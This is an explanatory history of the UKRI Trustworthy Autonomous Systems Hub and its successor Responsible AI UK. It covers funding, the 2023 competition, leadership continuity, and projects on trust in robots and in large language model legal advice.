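# From the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub to Responsible AI UK

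## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub before 2023

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) was a British research centre that studied robots, vehicles and software that can act with little human direction, and when people can and should rely on them. The University of Southampton ran it with the University of Nottingham and King's College London. Its director was Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton. It began work in September 2020 at the centre of a £33 million national programme. In 2023 a larger consortium, again led by Ramchurn, won the award that created Responsible AI UK, a programme on all kinds of AI. The government gave the amount as £31 million in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*.

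The Hub was funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding in the UK. UKRI has a budget of more than £6 billion, according to the government's profile, *UK Research and Innovation*. It consists of seven research councils, each covering its own disciplines, as well as Innovate UK, which supports businesses, and Research England, which funds English universities. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), managed the TAS programme on UKRI's behalf, but applicants could come from any discipline UKRI supports, including law and philosophy.

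### Autonomous, trustworthy and trusted

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human direction. UKRI (2021), in a call for research proposals, similarly described such systems as acting alone or alongside people "by sensing, reasoning and adapting" to a situation. This definition can include software that has no physical body. When the Hub launched, the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) listed automated software and "smart" devices as well as driverless cars, drones and robots. Software was therefore within the programme's scope from the start, regardless of how many projects focused on it.

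In November 2020, Ramchurn distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones in *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, an interview with the podcast host Sean Riley. He said a washing machine is automated but not autonomous because it follows specific rules in a controlled environment, so its owner knows what it will do. He contrasted it with a program that books a holiday on its own. The program has to choose the destination, route and departure time, and the traveller may not know what it bases those choices on.

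The Hub aimed to make such systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance. For UKRI, that meant that it works as expected for its purpose, that its makers have tested it to behave consistently, and that someone oversees it properly. A system is trusted if people actually rely on it, so it can easily be one without the other.

Ramchurn's example of the gap was the Nest, a thermostat that learns what temperature to keep a home at. He described a study in which users switched the learning feature off. Members of a family prefer different temperatures, so a device that sets the temperature for all of them will leave someone uncomfortable. A household can therefore lose trust in a thermostat that works exactly as its designers intended.

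Trusting a system too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. People who work with autonomous systems tend to rely on them too much and credit them with abilities they lack, according to earlier research summarised in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a conference paper on how robots might raise or lower a user's trust. At a Hub conference in 2021, Michael Nix, a clinical scientist at Leeds, said the goal for medical AI was the correct level of trust in each decision, and he counted both overconfidence and underconfidence as failures (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, *Trusting Machines?*, 2021).

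The distinction is also why the Hub needed more than engineers. When Riley asked whether the Hub would produce a certificate for trustworthy systems, Ramchurn said that many people wanted one and that the Hub meant to define the practices behind it. But he said a machine could pass every technical test and still fail among people who make decisions around it, or break the law of the country where it operates.

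### Ramchurn's research

Ramchurn's background was in multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how many programs or robots share information and coordinate their actions. An "agent" is any program or machine that can react to what it senses and communicate with others. Much of his research was on coordinating robots, including flying ones. His best-known work was a program that played fantasy football, a game in which players pick imaginary teams and score points based on real results. By his own account, it beat 99.9% of human players, and some people complained that a machine had taken the point out of the game.

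By the time the Hub opened, he was working on large teams of machines that operate alongside large teams of people. One of his main examples was disaster response, in which drones survey an area and ground robots look for casualties under rubble, while human rescuers supply information or clear obstacles from a robot's path. Dozens of machines produce far more data than one operator can follow, so he looked for ways to extract what the operator needs and keep the machines' behaviour predictable. Trust was already part of that problem, since a rescuer has to decide whether to act on what a drone reports.

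### The programme's money and dates

The TAS programme grew out of EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, in which researchers proposed subjects for large investments. UKRI paid for it from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which supported interdisciplinary research. Most accounts put the total at £33 million, but UKRI's 2021 call puts it at £33.7 million.

UKRI decided how the programme would be structured before choosing who would run it. The Hub competition opened in autumn 2019, and the drone industry association ARPAS-UK reproduced its terms in a notice titled *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. The programme would have a single coordinating Hub and several research nodes, which were separately funded teams. The Hub could receive up to £11.7 million for up to four years from 1 June 2020. Outline proposals were due on 12 December 2019, and successful outlines went on to peer review and an interview.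 UKRI announced on 4 June 2020 that Southampton had won.

Sources give two values for the Hub's grant. The call gives £11.7 million, which launch publicity rounded to £12 million. This is 80% of the full economic cost, the whole cost of a research project, of which UKRI normally pays 80% and the universities the rest. Eike Schneiders, a Hub researcher, gives £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*, a list of his own work. The larger figure is probably the full cost and the smaller one UKRI's share, although 80% of £14,069,722 is about £11.3 million.

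The Hub's dates are less certain. The planned start of 1 June 2020 fell three days before the announcement, and *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from the Nottingham research institute Horizon Digital Economy Research, says the Hub would begin work in September 2020. Four years from then would end in August 2024. The nodes started a little later. Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* lists that node as running from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024, the 42 months UKRI had planned for each node.

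### Six nodes or seven

UKRI planned seven nodes and funded six. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) summarised the December 2019 call for local applicants. The call offered up to £20.5 million for seven teams, at about £3 million each. The seven topics were trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. UKRI named the winners later in 2020 in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, which listed no node for responsibility.

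| Node | Leader at launch | University |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

In February 2021 UKRI returned to the missing topic, responsibility, offering £3 million for up to four smaller grants, each worth £400,000 to £700,000 and lasting 30 months from 1 January 2022. One went to a team led by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The grant was worth over £559,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. The team studied "responsibility gaps", cases where a machine makes a decision but cannot bear responsibility for it, and sought ways to make such systems answerable to people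 in healthcare, finance and the workplace.

The programme planned seven nodes but launched six, and sources that count seven are repeating the plan. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) still gave the number as seven in April 2022, more than a year after the six launched. The funding is consistent with six nodes, since £11.7 million for the Hub, about £18 million for six nodes and £3 million for responsibility add up to about £32.7 million.

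UKRI told applicants to the 2021 call to keep this new strand separate from responsible research and innovation (RRI), the practice of anticipating the effects of research, reflecting on them, involving those affected and acting on what is learned. RRI concerns how researchers behave, while the call was for methods of tracing who answers for a system's decisions and failures.

### What the Hub did

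Each node studied one aspect of trustworthiness in depth. The Hub connected the nodes, ran its own projects to fill gaps they left, and served as the programme's "shop window" for companies, government and researchers abroad. It began with more than 30 academics and 60 partner organisations, including BAE Systems, Boeing, Thales, the BBC, Microsoft Research and Unilever. Derek McAuley led the Nottingham group and Luc Moreau led the King's group.

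Much of this followed from UKRI's objectives for the programme, which were to build a research community, do creative work across disciplines and give outsiders one point of contact. Training seems to have been more the team's own idea. Ramchurn told Riley that such investments did not typically include a skills programme, and that he wanted one because the research would last only if people trained in it went on to build the systems. Middleton (2021), a member of the Hub's defence committee, told a defence workshop that plans in March 2021 included a network for doctoral students, new teaching material and placements in industry.

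The Hub also funded small starter projects by researchers anywhere in the UK through its "pump priming" scheme, at £50,000 to £150,000 each. Middleton put the budget at up to £5 million at full economic cost. King's College London reported £4 million, which is the same budget without the fifth that universities cover themselves. Middleton expected the scheme to fund 25 to 80 projects over four years. A round announced in August 2021 offered eight to ten twelve-month grants, and Horizon Digital Economy Research told applicants to combine disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities (*TAS Hub Pump priming programme*, 2021). Money within a large grant that its holders award to others is known as a flexible fund. Running one gave the Southampton team experience as a funder.

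The Hub's podcast for the public was *Living with AI*, on which Riley interviewed Ramchurn. Its audience was small at first, with just over 500 downloads by early 2021. For policymakers, the Hub reviewed the state of policy and answered government consultations. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* lists four responses, two on automated vehicles and two on data and algorithms. The Hub also worked with the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, on the 2021 conference at which Nix spoke. Health service staff and military specialists took part in the same discussions at the three-day meeting. The list of submissions does not show whether any of this work changed policy.

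### Early projects

Drones were a main subject for the Security node, a partnership of Lancaster and Cranfield universities. One problem was how to tell whether an unknown drone near a sensitive site was delivering a parcel, filming or preparing an attack. The researchers tried to infer the drone's purpose from its flight. Their method combined machine learning with the physics of how a drone is controlled, and worked backwards from observed movement to the kind of mission that would produce it. In its final report, the node (TAS-S, 2024) reported a 48.28% improvement over traditional methods across the classes of intention. This is the team's own figure, and because it is relative, it does not show how often the system would be right.

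The same node also studied the other half of the Hub's phrase, trust in practice, using autonomous road transport as its case. Its researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed a panel, and held focus groups and arts workshops with members of the public. People worried about hacking, malfunction and lost jobs, and about how the machines would handle events such as extreme weather. The node reported that people's trust in the machines correlated significantly with their trust in regulators, their trust in manufacturers, and their experience of automated systems. These correlations don't show which comes first, but they suggest that a carmaker could improve its vehicle and still gain little trust if the public doubts the regulator.

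A starter project, "Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)", reached a similar conclusion. It ran from April 2021 to April 2022 with researchers from Nottingham and elsewhere, and began with a workshop in which experts were split into three discussion groups. In *Workshop Report*, McGarry, Lindley and colleagues (2022) concluded that trust is a "distributed concern", meaning that it depends on many relationships and interests around a machine and not only on the machine itself. The evidence is thin, because 16 of the 22 participants came from universities, five from industry and one from the media. The workshop shows how specialists think about trust but is little guide to what the public thinks.

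Other starter funding supported work with a robot called Kaspar. Farshid Amirabdollahian's team at the University of Hertfordshire, which was not one of the three Hub universities, used it with autistic children to investigate whether a robot that explains causes ("this happened because of that") could help them learn. Kaspar was on show again in March 2024, when the programme presented its work in London. The brochure, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists 26 exhibition booths, roughly half of them about robots, swarms or vehicles. The exhibits included smart wheelchairs, robotic grippers and a system for robot-assisted triage in hospital emergency departments. Others did not need a robot, such as a decision-support tool for oesophageal cancer and a program that plays folk tunes.

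## The national competition and the £31 million award, 2022 to 2023

RAI UK was a new grant, which UKRI awarded through an open national competition while the TAS Hub was still at work. The Hub's own grant grew separately, from £12 million to £13.5 million, according to *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the University of Southampton's research magazine. In the same issue, the university reported that it had "won" £31 million for Responsible AI UK, and that Ramchurn headed both programmes. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the computer scientist Wendy Hall, introducing the issue, called the new programme the "Responsible and Trustworthy AI Hub".

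### How UKRI chose the winner

UKRI set out the competition's terms in *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a call for proposals from universities, research institutes, health service bodies and other eligible organisations. It would make a single award, to a leadership team that would do research, fund other people's research and connect existing AI work across the country.

In an equality assessment of the planned competition, UKRI (2022) said it had consulted the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), university contacts and "current relevant grant holders", among others. It did not name the grant holders, so they may or may not have included the Hub's leaders.

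The competition opened around the start of December 2022. *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a University of Cambridge notice for local researchers, is dated 1 December and lists 11 January as the closing date, but UKRI's deadline for applications was 4pm on 23 February 2023. Before then, applicants had to send UKRI a notice of intent with the investigators' names and a 200-word description. The main document in the full application was an eight-page case for support, with two pages on the leaders' track record and six on the scientific and investment case. UKRI would reject any proposal already submitted to another of its schemes. A researcher could join two bids but lead only one.

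UKRI left out the written peer review it had used when choosing the Hub. Research council staff would first remove bids that fell outside the subject. An expert panel from several disciplines would then read the rest and pick the teams to interview, although UKRI could skip this step if few bids arrived. Interviews would follow two weeks later, with the principal investigator and up to four colleagues. The panel would give feedback during the interview, and the team would have a break to work out better answers before going back in.

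Fit with the call and research quality counted most in the scoring, followed by national importance. The applicants' track record and the management of resources were formally lesser criteria. But UKRI said the interview questions would focus mainly on the leadership team and on quality, so the applicants mattered more than the order of the criteria suggests.

The award was open to competition, but the number and strength of the rival bids are unknown. UKRI expected "a high level of interest" but also said it was looking for "a few high-quality bids". Neither UKRI nor the government named a losing team or gave the number of bids when they announced the result. Times Higher Education's independent report, *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023), does not mention rivals either.

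### Terms that suited an existing network

Several of the conditions would have been easier for a team like the Hub's to meet. Every bid needed representatives of UKRI's existing AI investments in its leadership team, support from across those investments, and a credible plan for working with them. Bids without existing links to a number of them were "unlikely to be competitive". UKRI also expressly allowed the leaders of any investment it funded to join the new team, and Ramchurn already directed one. His team had also run a flexible fund, and under research quality the panel would assess, among other things, the management of such funds.

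The timetable also helped the Hub. The grant had to start on 1 May 2023, 67 days after applications closed. In that time UKRI had to hold the panel and the interviews and make an offer, and the winner had to have its staff in place by the first day. A new consortium would have had to find managers, finance staff and administrators before it knew whether it had won, whereas the Hub already employed people who did this work. UKRI also ruled out extensions beyond the end date of 31 March 2028, except in circumstances covered by equality law, and left the universities to pay for any overrun.

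None of this means that UKRI wrote the call for Southampton. Leaders of other large UKRI investments could have met the same conditions. UKRI also kept two obvious allies neutral: the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, would not write letters of support for any bidder. The winner would have to work closely with both, but applicants did not need to have done so before. (This sits a little awkwardly with the criteria, where "a history of engagement" with national institutes appears as one sign of a suitable consortium.)

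The Hub could not have bid in its existing form, because its three universities were all in England and UKRI also wanted strong links with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. UKRI warned that a bid would fail unless its members represented, directly or through partners, a large cross-section of the AI research that already had funding. These conditions favoured people who ran a national network, but required them to widen it.

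### What £31 million meant

UKRI offered up to £25 million at the usual 80% of full economic cost. The full cost was therefore £25 million ÷ 0.8, or £31.25 million, which left £6.25 million for the universities to cover. The University of Cambridge listed a total budget of £31.2 million and an award of up to £25 million. The "£31 million" in the later announcements is almost certainly the full cost, rounded down.

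The £12 million usually quoted for the Hub counts only UKRI's share, whereas the £31 million for the new award includes other funding. On these figures, the new award was more than two and a half times as large. UKRI's share alone was a little over twice as large, at £25 million against £11.7 million, and had to last nearly five years instead of four.

UKRI fixed how much the winner could spend each year. The full costs in the table follow from the 80% rule.

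| Financial year | UKRI's share | Full economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to 2024 | £4m | £5m |
| 2024 to 2025 | £6m | £7.5m |
| 2025 to 2026 | £5m | £6.25m |
| 2026 to 2027 | £5m | £6.25m |
| 2027 to 2028 | £5m | £6.25m |
| Total | £25m | £31.25m |

The team could not move money between the first two years, but UKRI had some freedom to adjust the last three. The offer also depended on the business department and the Treasury approving UKRI's case for the spending.

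UKRI suggested splitting the initial money into three roughly equal parts, or about £8.3 million each. One would pay for the leaders, their staff and research specified in the bid. The other two would be flexible funds, one for research led by the consortium and one for everyone else, which the winner would give out through small competitions and joint work with other organisations. About two-thirds of UKRI's money would therefore have no fixed project when the grant began, so the bidders were applying to allocate funding as much as to do research.

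Applicants had to explain how they would decide who got the flexible money, and UKRI would advise on the process after the award. An independent advisory board, including a member appointed by UKRI, had to meet at least every six months. Projects paid for from the flexible funds would receive 80% of their full cost. RAI UK applied that rule in its first large competition, which offered up to four grants of £2 million to £3.5 million each, according to the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023).

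UKRI also said the winner might receive another £5 million. Within six months of starting, the winner was to submit a plan for the later years, including how it might spend this extra money in year two. Approval would raise UKRI's share to £30 million and the full cost to £37.5 million. In May 2024 UKRI announced an additional £4 million in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, but did not say whether this came from the possible £5 million. The timing fits, since the programme was just entering its second year, but the amounts differ. UKRI's 80% share of a £5 million full cost would be £4 million, but the call had already given the £5 million as UKRI's share.

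RAI UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), gives the total as £35 million, which is the original £31 million plus the £4 million. If the £4 million was only UKRI's share, this total adds UKRI's share of one award to the full cost of the other. UKRI would be paying about £29 million towards a full cost of about £36 million.

Another condition affected what the programme could study. The first two years were for building relationships across all the disciplines UKRI supports, but the last three were to be "primarily for research within EPSRC's remit", meaning mainly engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. UKRI attributed this to the source of the funding. It later named EPSRC and the Technology Missions Fund, a £250 million fund for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology, as backers of RAI UK. The later years probably relied more on EPSRC's money.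 UKRI left room to change the plan at a review in year two, but the original terms promised only two years of support across all disciplines, even though the programme was meant to unite engineers with lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars.

### What UKRI meant by responsible and trustworthy AI

The call did not contain a finished definition. Working out what "responsible and trustworthy" meant, and how the meaning differed between fields and industries, was one of the winner's first tasks. UKRI did list the kinds of technology it thought were missing:

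- AI that reflects human and social values such as fairness
- AI designed for privacy and transparency, and to limit unjust bias
- AI that the people it affects can understand
- AI that is reliable, robust, safe and secure

UKRI also wanted people to be able to investigate a system when it failed. Bias was its main example of why this work had to start early. Developers could not easily remove bias from a system once businesses and the public were using it, so they had to consider the data and the people involved from the start.

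UKRI treated responsible AI as a research subject in its own right, separate from RRI, as it had treated responsibility in its 2021 call. The subject covered the technology, its regulation and its use in business and society, and was not confined to robots or vehicles. UKRI had therefore made the move to AI of every kind a condition of the competition before Ramchurn's team decided on it.

UKRI's reasons were largely economic. It thought AI would fall short of its potential without public trust and ways to verify how it worked, and that British expertise in responsible AI could give the country a competitive advantage. It cited a report by EPSRC and the US National Science Foundation that rated responsible AI the most important subject for further UK-US academic research. It also admitted that its councils had funded the field in a "piecemeal" way.

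The outcomes UKRI wanted by the end of the grant included greater public trust in AI, wider acceptance of it across industries, and faster adoption. They did not include people relying less on systems that don't deserve their trust. Elsewhere in the call, UKRI did say that people should understand the limits of AI well enough to make informed choices. But if a programme is judged on whether acceptance rises, the people running it have a reason to prefer reassuring findings.

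### The announcement and the consortium

The winning bid had a different name, which the University of Southampton's *AI UK* gives in full as "AI UK: Creating An International Ecosystem For Responsible AI Research And Innovation". The grant's summary mentions generative AI, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as technologies with large effects on society, so the Hub's old subject became one example among several. The team proposed four strands of work, which match the activities UKRI had listed quite closely: building and managing the network, research and innovation, skills, and engagement with the public and policymakers. UKRI had distinguished RRI, as a practice, from the subject of the research. The team made RRI one of its "fundamental principles", and so part of how it would carry out the research.

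The programme started on 1 May 2023, but the public did not hear of it until 14 June, when the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, announced the award in a speech at London Tech Week. It was the largest part of the package described in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The rest was £13 million for projects on net zero, £8 million for two research fellowships and £2 million for feasibility studies in businesses. Because the announcement came later than the start, some accounts date RAI UK's launch to June, including *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question.

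Eight universities formed the consortium. Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London came from the Hub. The other five were Cambridge, University College London, Glasgow, Swansea and Queen's University Belfast, so the consortium had members in all four UK nations. Partners outside the universities included BT Group, the Royal College of Surgeons and the nightclub company Ministry of Sound, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. King's reported its share of the award as £5 million in *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023), about a sixth of the announced total.

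Most of the universities' announcements repeated UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* almost word for word and add little independent evidence about why the bid succeeded. Ramchurn's own comments give a better idea of what he wanted to do with the award. In *UKRI pledges £50m to develop 'trustworthy' AI*, he told The Engineer that technologists tend to call AI trustworthy once they have tested it in well-defined settings, but that the public, government and industry may still not trust it. His example was a system that works correctly but uses people's personal data in ways they would not want. He had made the same argument about autonomous machines in 2020 and was now applying it to AI in general.

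He added in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) that people would trust AI only if researchers also understood how it affected users' wellbeing and rights and wider society. He said in the same statement that AI "won't threaten humanity", but Hall, who was joining him in the leadership team, wrote in her introduction to the university's magazine that summer that the risks could, in the extreme, include an existential threat.

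## People, methods and projects that carried over, 2023 to 2025

RAI UK and the TAS Hub ran side by side for about a year. RAI UK began on 1 May 2023, two months before the Hub held its first academic symposium, in Edinburgh. By the time the Hub held its closing showcase on 5 and 6 March 2024, RAI UK was already funding its own projects.

The showcase, held at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London, combined an exhibition with talks on health, transport, defence, energy, regulation and the arts. Speakers from outside the programme included staff of the self-driving car company Wayve, the Law Commission and the Military Aviation Authority. The TAS Hub and RAI UK teams had already mixed by then. The TAS Hub's printed event programme lists Prokar Dasgupta, Jack Stilgoe and Sana Khareghani as giving the opening talks on health, transport and regulation, and all three appear among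 RAI UK's leaders in its report for that year.

RAI UK launched a new brand and held the first meeting of its partner network on 22 March, just over two weeks later. Henry Tse of BAE Systems, one of the Hub's original partners, sat on the showcase's final panel and attended the RAI UK meeting.

### Who stayed and who joined

In its first annual report, RAI UK listed 16 leaders, at least six of whom had worked for the Hub. The table compares the main people in both programmes around 2024, including two members of the operations team.

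| Person | TAS Hub | RAI UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopal Ramchurn | Director | Chief executive |
| Joel Fischer | Research director | Chair of research |
| Kate Devlin | Advocacy and engagement director | Deputy chair of public engagement and policy |
| Derek McAuley | Head of the Nottingham group at launch | Chair of special projects |
| Wendy Hall | Researcher | Chair of the Ambassadors Council |
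| Elvira Perez Vallejos | Worked on RRI and EDI | Chair of equities |
| Virginia Portillo | Worked on RRI and EDI | RRI and EDI coordinator |
| Angela Westley | Managed operations | Head of operations |
| Gina Neff | None found | Deputy chief executive |
| Matt Jones | None found | Chief operating officer |
| Muffy Calder | None found | Chair of skills |
| Michael Boniface | Impact director | None listed |
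| Carmine Ventre | Deputy director | None listed |

Ramchurn kept the top job, but the two executives alongside him, Neff from Cambridge and Jones from Swansea, were new. Hall's link with the Hub was looser than Fischer's or Devlin's. The University of Southampton names her among the Hub's researchers, but she may not have helped to manage it. Perez Vallejos and Portillo did much the same work in both programmes. At the showcase, Perez Vallejos gave the overview of the Hub in a session on inclusive and responsible research, and Portillo co-chaired the discussion of RRI and EDI.

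Boniface and Ventre still held their Hub posts in March 2024, but neither is on RAI UK's list, although both their universities stayed in the consortium. Luc Moreau, who led the King's group when the Hub opened, and all six original node leaders are also missing from the list. The reasons for these absences are unknown.

Below the leadership there was more continuity, at least in where people worked. RAI UK's first report profiles ten operations staff and 15 core researchers, all at Southampton, Nottingham or King's. These were the Hub's three original universities, although the consortium had grown to eight. Some of the 25 may not have worked for the Hub, but the pattern fits UKRI's demand that the winner have its staff in place on the first day.

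Bashar Nuseibeh took over from Fischer as research chair in July 2025. He is a professor of computing at the Open University, which was not one of the eight founding members. He works on software engineering, including systems that combine software with physical machinery. In RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025*, he said he wanted the programme to do more on dependable AI engineering, on how organisations deploy AI, and on sustainability.

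### The projects of April 2023

In April 2023, before RAI UK existed, the Hub commissioned a series of projects to prepare for it. According to RAI UK, the Hub designed them to lead into the new programme's research and shorten its start-up time. This research was the "Coordinating Keystone", an in-house programme under Fischer in which early-career researchers would look for gaps between the projects that RAI UK funded elsewhere.

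RAI UK's report describes four of these projects. One, TAS RRI Legacy & Impact, collected what the Hub and related networks had learned about responsible research. Its team held workshops with researchers and partners, wrote new guidance, and started a network called R3 for artists, designers and technologists.

The Telepresence Robot Playground was about semi-autonomous mobile robots that let a person be present somewhere from a distance. Museums and workplaces already use these robots, but fitting them into a building and its routines is hard. The team explored trust and accessibility with members of the public and ended by putting a robot in a local art gallery.

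The TAS-GAIL ("Go Ahead I'm Listening") team programmed a small commercial robot, the MiRo-E, to act like an attentive listener by nodding and blinking while someone talked to it. They wanted to know whether this would lead people to trust the robot too much or tell it too much about themselves. They released their system for other researchers to use.

*Embodied Active Listening* (2026) describes a later experiment on a similar question, which used a Miro robot and may not have been part of TAS-GAIL. Twenty people met the robot in three conditions: it stayed still, responded to them with listening cues, or gave the same kind of cues at random. People sometimes misread the cues, but they trusted the robot more when it was responsive. The sample was small, but if the effect is real, it supports TAS-GAIL's concern, because a robot's nodding is no evidence that it will handle what people say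 safely.

### REGALS and legal advice

The fourth project, REGALS (Responsible Employment of Generative AI for Legal Services), applied the Hub's question about trust to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a paper of the same name, the team planned to check whether a model's legal advice was sound, test how far lay people and lawyers relied on it, ask lawyers what they thought of it, and write recommendations for lawyers who use such models.

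Two papers appear to have come from *REGALS*, a University of Southampton project led by Eike Schneiders, with the psychologist Tina Seabrooke as a researcher. Schneiders and Seabrooke are the first two authors on both papers, and both papers credit the Hub's grant and RAI UK's. One also opens with almost the same words as the project's description.

For *A Survey of Lay People's Willingness to Generate Legal Advice*, Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 people online, but a technical fault left answers from only 105. Nearly all had used a language model. Only 17 had used one for legal advice, but 45% said they were somewhat or extremely likely to do so in future. The figure was 58% for tenancy problems and 25% for suing or being sued. Some answers concerned Portuguese or Polish law, so this was not a survey of the British public.

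After the survey on whether people would seek a model's advice, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would feel confident acting on it. *Objection Overruled!* reports their three experiments, with 288 people in total. They wrote 18 legal questions on traffic, planning and property, modelled on real ones posted online. Three British lawyers and GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, each supplied short answers. The lawyers did not see the model's answers.

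In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from lawyers and nine from the model. They rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. The researchers told half of the participants whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom knew the source.

| Group | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
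| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred the model's advice, and the second experiment found the same preference by a smaller margin. People who knew the source showed no significant preference. The evidence that labelling the source removes the preference is much weaker. The test of whether labels changed the gap only just reached significance, and the team's second measure gave only "anecdotal" support.

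In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. They did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, the average participant had a 59% probability of ranking the lawyer's answer as more likely to be written by a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues could not say why people preferred the model. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but scored as harder to read, so people may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. The researchers also noted that lawyers tend to hedge, while models' answers often sound more certain than they should.

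The experiments measured whether people trusted the advice, but nobody checked whether it was right or, in the Hub's terms, trustworthy. This is the study's largest gap. A preference for the model would be harmless if its advice were as good as the lawyers'. REGALS had made legal soundness the first of its four steps. One question concerned a ticket issued under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated that name and explained what the law prohibited, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that instead.

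The experiments had smaller limits too. Each area of law had a single lawyer, one of whom co-wrote the paper, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. The participants also had nothing at stake. In a skills project funded by RAI UK, the Open University cited the experiments and wrote that people are "more likely to act" on a model's advice, but the participants only reported how confident they would feel.

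Figures from people with real legal problems are somewhat reassuring. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, found that only 6% of those who used AI relied on it alone. Most also tried other sources, such as government websites, advice centres or relatives. However, those who used AI were less likely than other people to have seen a solicitor or barrister.

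### Cards for planning research

RAI UK also inherited tools for running research. The best documented is a deck of cards for responsible research and innovation (RRI), which the Horizon institute at Nottingham developed with the Hub. The deck combines the AREA framework, which lists four things a research team should do (anticipate, reflect, engage and act), with the "4 Ps", which list what the team should think about (purpose, product, people and process). Each card combines one item from each list, which gives 16 possible pairs.

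TAS-GAIL can illustrate how a card works, although its team may not have used the deck. "Anticipate" with "product" would lead the team to ask what could go wrong once people had the robot. One answer is that people might tell secrets to a robot that listens well, which is the risk the project set out to test. "Engage" with "people" might lead the team to ask whether to involve lonely or vulnerable users before settling the design.

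A second deck covers EDI. Portillo and her colleagues presented the RRI cards at the Hub's 2023 symposium, where Peter Craigon and colleagues introduced the EDI cards as work in progress. In May 2024 RAI UK brought its funded teams to Nottingham, where they used both decks to compare the strengths and weaknesses of their own projects. RAI UK, which organised the day, called it "inspiring and thought-provoking", but a better test of its value would be whether any team changed its plans afterwards.

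RAI UK also funded RAKE, a project on responsible innovation whose team included Perez Vallejos and Portillo. One of its aims was to keep card kits and similar tools in use for longer. At its showcase, the Hub had "EDI Allies" in yellow lanyards whom anyone could approach about harassment, and RAI UK promised allies at its own events too.

### Sandpits and follow-on projects

RAI UK held its first sandpit in June 2024, for 27 researchers from across the programme, and said it was building on the Hub's experience. Sandpits, which EPSRC uses, are residential workshops where researchers who may not know each other form teams and design projects. The organisers set a much more open brief than making a machine trustworthy, asking how responsible AI could bring "delight, flourishing and fulfilment" to people and communities.

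RAI UK's report describes three projects alongside the sandpit. One would design teams of robots to work with groups of people in healthcare, a subject close to Ramchurn's earlier research. Another would collect stories about AI from creative communities and turn them into art. The third, CulturAI, would look for ways to write instructions for AI models so that their answers respect different cultures. RAI UK wanted early-career researchers to lead such projects.

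RAI UK then took the sandpit format abroad, planning a four-day event for more than 30 researchers in September 2024 with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It later listed collaborative projects from sandpits in India among its achievements.

Some Hub research continued through RAI UK's ordinary competitions. The Hub project "Building Trustworthy Autonomous Oversight" led to a partnership between Sussex, Sheffield and Johns Hopkins universities. The researchers were developing software that sorts campaign spending into categories for the UK's Electoral Commission, and wanted to adapt it for regulators in other countries.

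### Partners in Texas and Europe

RAI UK funded a project that kept the Hub's name, the "TAS Hub and Good Systems Strategic Partnership". The Hub was already working with Good Systems, a research programme on responsible AI at the University of Texas at Austin. The partnership was one of 11 international projects that RAI UK chose from 78 proposals, and the 11 projects began in February 2024.

Fischer and Devlin were in both the partnership's team and RAI UK's leadership, and Fischer chaired the group that ran RAI UK's research funding. A fair process would have kept both of them out of the decision. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when the people who distribute a flexible fund also work in the field it supports, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how open the competition was.

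The partners held a workshop in Austin in March 2024 on robots in public places, such as delivery robots and driverless shuttles, a subject that could have belonged to the TAS programme. In July, 15 people spent a week in Matlock Bath, Derbyshire, designing projects on unequal access to healthcare and health technology. This event had a broader subject, the effect of AI on health inequality in Britain and the United States.

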